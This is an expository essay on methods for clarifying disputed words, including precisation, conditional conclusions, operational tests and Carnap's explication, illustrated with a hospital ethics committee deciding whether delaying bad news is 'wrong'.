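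Another test case is Chalmers's argument against materialism, which uses "zombies", beings physically just like people but without consciousness. Fischer and Sytsma (2021), in *Zombie intuitions*, found that people judged such beings differently when the researchers called them "duplicates", and took this as evidence that associations with ordinary zombies were influencing people's judgments. Chalmers replied on The Brains Blog (2022) that the result was unsurprising, because "zombie" means by stipulation that the being isn't conscious, while "duplicate" leaves the question open. This is a good reply, since people who kept strictly to his stipulation would also have treated the two words differently, but it doesn't show that people do keep to the stipulation.

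Judges sometimes consider a term's ordinary meaning even when a law defines the term. Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under a law against chemical weapons, a term the law defined broadly enough to cover almost any harmful use of a toxic chemical. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled for Bond. According to Marquette University Law School's *Bond v. United States*, the Court found the law ambiguous largely because the definition went so far beyond what people ordinarily call a chemical weapon. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that no earlier opinion had allowed a term's ordinary meaning to override a clear definition.

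Scalia sometimes approved of judges considering the ordinary meaning of a defined term. In *Bryan Garner on Words*, Garner recalls that he and Scalia, his co-author, applauded a 2012 Connecticut decision that a "hand-held scanner" had to be something people could hold in their hands, even though the law's definition didn't say so. The ordinary meaning filled a gap in that definition, whereas Scalia thought it contradicted the definition in Bond's case.

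Nobody can drift back to the ordinary meaning of "withholding" if the committee's motion says "three days' silence" instead.

### Listing sharper readings

Another option is to list what a sentence might mean and choose a meaning only if the choice matters. Arne Naess called this precisation. In *A Plea for Pluralism in Philosophy and Physics* (1970), he defines one sentence as more precise than another if it rules out at least one interpretation that the other allows, and allows none that the other rules out. Naess thought that people should be only as definite as their task requires. It can be enough to say that a ship is "of 10,000 tons", though an expert at Lloyd's Register of Shipping might need 500 words to explain exactly what that means.

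The method has four steps:

1. Write down the sentence that people disagree about.
2. List the sharper readings that somebody in the discussion might reasonably have in mind.
3. Decide for each reading whether the sentence is true.
4. If every reading gives the same answer, stop. Otherwise choose a reading, or treat the different readings as separate questions.

Van Laar applies this method to the sentence "The *Santa Maria* was a fast ship". The ship was slow by the standards of a modern sailing boat. By fifteenth-century standards it could sail fast, but it had to sail slowly to stay with the smaller ships accompanying it. People comparing it with modern boats don't need to ask whether "fast" refers to how it sailed or how it could have sailed. The sentence is false on both readings, so in van Laar's terms it is precise enough for that conversation. If they are discussing the fifteenth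 century, the sentence is too imprecise, because it is false on the first reading and true on the second.

### Three meanings of "wrong"

The committee can do the same with "wrong". Suppose its members have three meanings in mind: an act that violates the patient's right to know, one that leads to worse outcomes than the alternative, and one that patients who understood the situation would reject.

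They also need some facts. Suppose the doctor has asked the patient, who said they want to hear every result as soon as it comes in. Treatment for the second condition works slightly better if it starts before the operation, and the doctor can't start it without telling the patient. The news will be upsetting, but the medical benefit is worth more than a few days of peace of mind.

| Meaning of "wrong" | Tell now | Wait |
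| --- | --- | --- |
| Violates the patient's right to know | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Leads to worse outcomes | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Informed patients would reject it | Not wrong | Wrong |

The three meanings give the same answers, so the committee can advise the doctor to tell the patient now without choosing between them.

Now suppose the same case, except that the patient has asked the doctor not to tell them any results until after the operation. Suppose that patients can give up their right to know, and that most patients who understood the situation would reject a doctor who overrode such a request for a slight medical benefit. Suppose also that this benefit still outweighs the distress of getting unwanted news.

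| Meaning of "wrong" | Tell now | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violates the patient's right to know | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Leads to worse outcomes | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Informed patients would reject it | Wrong | Not wrong |

Now each meaning gives a different result. Under the first, the doctor may either tell the patient or wait. Under the second, the doctor must tell the patient, and under the third, the doctor must wait.

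The committee members disagree about whether a slight medical benefit justifies overriding the patient's request, so they would do better to discuss that than to look for a definition. Choosing one would only restart the argument, as it did with "dignity".

They should also check the facts again. Only the second meaning counts against waiting, and only because early treatment works slightly better. If a specialist says the treatment works just as well after the operation, telling the patient now would cause distress for no benefit. Waiting would then be acceptable under all three meanings, and the committee would again need no definition.

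### Conditional conclusions

Each row of the tables supports a conditional conclusion, such as "If 'wrong' means 'leads to worse outcomes', then waiting is wrong." People reach such a conclusion by adopting an assumption, arguing from it, and keeping it in the conclusion. Someone who rejects the assumption can still check the argument, so the surgeon and the chaplain could agree on every row of both tables.

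In the first table, it is tempting to go further and drop the "if":

1. If "wrong" means "violates the patient's right to know", waiting is wrong.
2. If "wrong" means "leads to worse outcomes", waiting is wrong.
3. If "wrong" means "informed patients would reject it", waiting is wrong.
4. "Wrong" means one of these three things.
5. So waiting is wrong.

The argument is valid, but nobody has shown that step 4 is true. Perhaps the lawyer thinks that an act is wrong only if it breaks the hospital's rules, and the rules allow a delay of three days. So the members should all add their own meanings of "wrong" to the list before anyone fills in the table. Even then, they might all have overlooked the correct meaning. They could still say that waiting is wrong under every meaning that anyone in the room accepts, which is a good enough reason to act by Thursday.

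When the answers differ, the committee can give the doctor conditional advice, as long as the doctor can find out whether the condition holds. "If the patient wants to know, tell them today" is useful because the doctor can ask. "If only outcomes matter, tell them today" leaves the doctor to settle the moral question that the committee left open. People also tend to drop the conditions when they repeat a conclusion, so a colleague who missed the meeting may hear only that the committee found waiting wrong.

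### Putting a test in place of a word

People can sometimes replace a word with something they can observe. According to the CNRS entry, an operational definition gives a procedure for finding the things a word applies to, without saying what they essentially are. For instance, one can test whether 91 is prime by dividing it by smaller numbers. It isn't, because 7 goes into it 13 times.

Unlike the test for prime numbers, tests for vaguer words sometimes give the wrong answer. In most American states, people break the law if they drive with at least 0.08% alcohol in their blood, even if they drive perfectly. A police officer can measure alcohol much more easily than fitness to drive. But some people drive badly after one drink, so states also have laws against driving while impaired, whatever the driver's alcohol level.

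People should choose a test before they know the result, try it on cases they are already sure about, and remember that it can be wrong. The surgeon worries that the patient isn't ready for the news, so the committee could agree that the doctor will ask the patient and treat a clear yes as readiness. A patient might say yes out of politeness, but that is still better evidence than the surgeon's guess.

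A test is more controversial when people disagree about whether it measures the right thing. Travis M. (2025), in *Rarely Noticed Choices That Shape Your Debates*, imagines two friends discussing whether machines could be conscious. One suggests defining consciousness by behaviour, such as telling people about pain, because nobody can prove that anyone else is conscious. The other replies that there is still a fact about whether a machine is conscious, and that we should use a different word for machines that only behave as if they were conscious. The second friend's advice is sensible even for people who like the test, because calling what it measures "pain reports" lets them use the results without implying that they have settled whether machines are conscious.

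### Carnap's explication

Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher of science, proposed a more ambitious way to replace a vague concept, which he called explication. It has two stages. First, people use examples and informal explanations to make clear which use of the word they care about. Tarski, for example, wanted an exact account of "true" as in "true sentence", not as in "true friend". Then they replace the old concept, for that purpose, with a more exact one. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, sets out Carnap's four criteria for the new concept, with Carnap's own example of replacing "warmer" with "temperature":

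- **Similarity:** people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. When one thing feels warmer than another, it usually has a higher temperature.
- **Exactness:** the new concept has explicit rules. People can measure temperature with a thermometer.
- **Fruitfulness:** the new concept helps people to state general laws. The law that connects the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas is one example.
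- **Simplicity:** the rules and laws are as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Carnap's four criteria for an explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one, are similarity to the original concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. All four are matters of degree, and they can conflict. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish, which made their concept of fish less similar to the everyday one but more useful for biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap thought that people need an explication only if a concept isn't exact enough for their purpose. He also allowed several explications of the same concept.

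Carnap used this method to separate two things scientists can mean when they say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H absolutely if P(H | E), the probability of H after the evidence comes in, is above some threshold, say 50%. It confirms H incrementally if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H beforehand.

Suppose a test result raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1% to 20%. The result confirms the diagnosis incrementally, because the probability rose, but not absolutely, because the patient probably doesn't have the disease. Two doctors who argue about whether the test "confirmed" the diagnosis could both be right. The philosopher Carl Hempel showed that some plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Some of these assumptions are about absolute confirmation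 and others about incremental confirmation, so the problem disappears once people separate the two. Carnap, who drew this distinction, failed to keep them apart in places in the first edition of his own book.

### Does explication change the subject?

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication does not solve typical philosophical problems about everyday concepts, but only manages "to change the subject". He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart.

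Pinder explains the objection with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only Jessica or only Luke is mistaken. So the plate apparently isn't warm, cold or anything in between, which is hard to believe. If they talk about temperature instead, they can use a thermometer and the puzzle doesn't arise. But replacing the concept that puzzled them doesn't show them what was wrong with the original reasoning, or why it seemed convincing.

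Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some others. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a precision cutter called a microtome, and nobody would accuse the bacteriologist of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife properly. Carnap also thought that many philosophical problems arise only because everyday language is vague, and that it is no loss if they disappear when people use more exact words.

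The philosopher Patrick Maher pointed out that the bacteriologist in the analogy never had a question about pocketknives, whereas Strawson was writing about people who have questions about everyday concepts. A better concept for a different job won't help someone who wants to understand the everyday concept of warmth.

Even so, Maher thinks explication can help such a person indirectly. Trying to state a claim exactly often reveals that it was ambiguous, as with "confirm". A proof about the exact concept may also suggest an argument about the everyday one. Pinder accepts this, but notes that it works only if people keep the old concept and compare it with the new one, whereas Strawson's objection was to replacing the old one.

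Whether explication changes the subject therefore depends on what people wanted to know. Astronomers who redefined "planet" wanted to classify objects in space well, so it didn't matter much that they had changed the everyday concept. The chaplain, however, wants to know whether waiting is wrong. Suppose the committee replaces "wrong" with "breaks the rule that doctors must report results within 24 hours". The replacement is exact and simple, and anyone can check whether it applies. But she can still ask whether a doctor who keeps the rule is doing wrong, so the committee has not answered her question.

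The hospital might still want the rule, because its managers can't meet about every test result. Brun (2015) distinguishes explication, which serves a theory, from making a concept more exact for purely practical reasons. The managers would be doing the second, and they don't need to claim to have discovered what "wrong" means.

### When clarifying is worth the trouble

These methods all take time, and most words don't need any of them. A rough rule is to clarify a word when

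p × L > c

where p is the chance that the word will cause a harmful misunderstanding, L is the cost of that misunderstanding, and c is the cost of clarifying the word.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the doctor has a 30% chance of misunderstanding "withholding" in the committee's motion, and that sorting out the results would take 20 hours of staff time. The expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6 hours. Six members can clarify the word in five minutes, which takes half an hour of staff time in total, so they should clarify it.

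For "wrong", suppose the chance is 5% and the loss is again 20 hours. The expected loss is 1 hour. Defining "wrong" would take far longer than that, so the committee should leave it undefined.

Staff time is a poor measure of harm to a patient, though, and a larger L could reverse the second result. If a misunderstanding about "wrong" would do as much harm as losing 10,000 hours, the expected loss is 500 hours, which seems to justify a long seminar on ethics. But the rule assumes that clarifying the word will prevent the misunderstanding. To allow for failure, one can multiply the left side by the chance that clarification will work. The climate panel's table of definitions, for example, did little to help its readers. The committee has almost no chance of agreeing on a definition of "wrong" by Thursday, and a later one would be too late to prevent the misunderstanding.

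Legislators have more reason than committees to define words, because many more people will read what they write. If 100,000 people read a law, and each has a 1% chance of making a mistake that wastes an hour, the expected loss is 1,000 hours. A drafter who could prevent half of those mistakes with 40 hours of work should do so.

The hardest number to estimate is p, and people will probably underestimate it, since they tend to assume that others use words as they do. The committee can easily check before it votes by having each member write down, without conferring, whether three days' silence counts as withholding. If they all write the same answer, they can move on to the next item.
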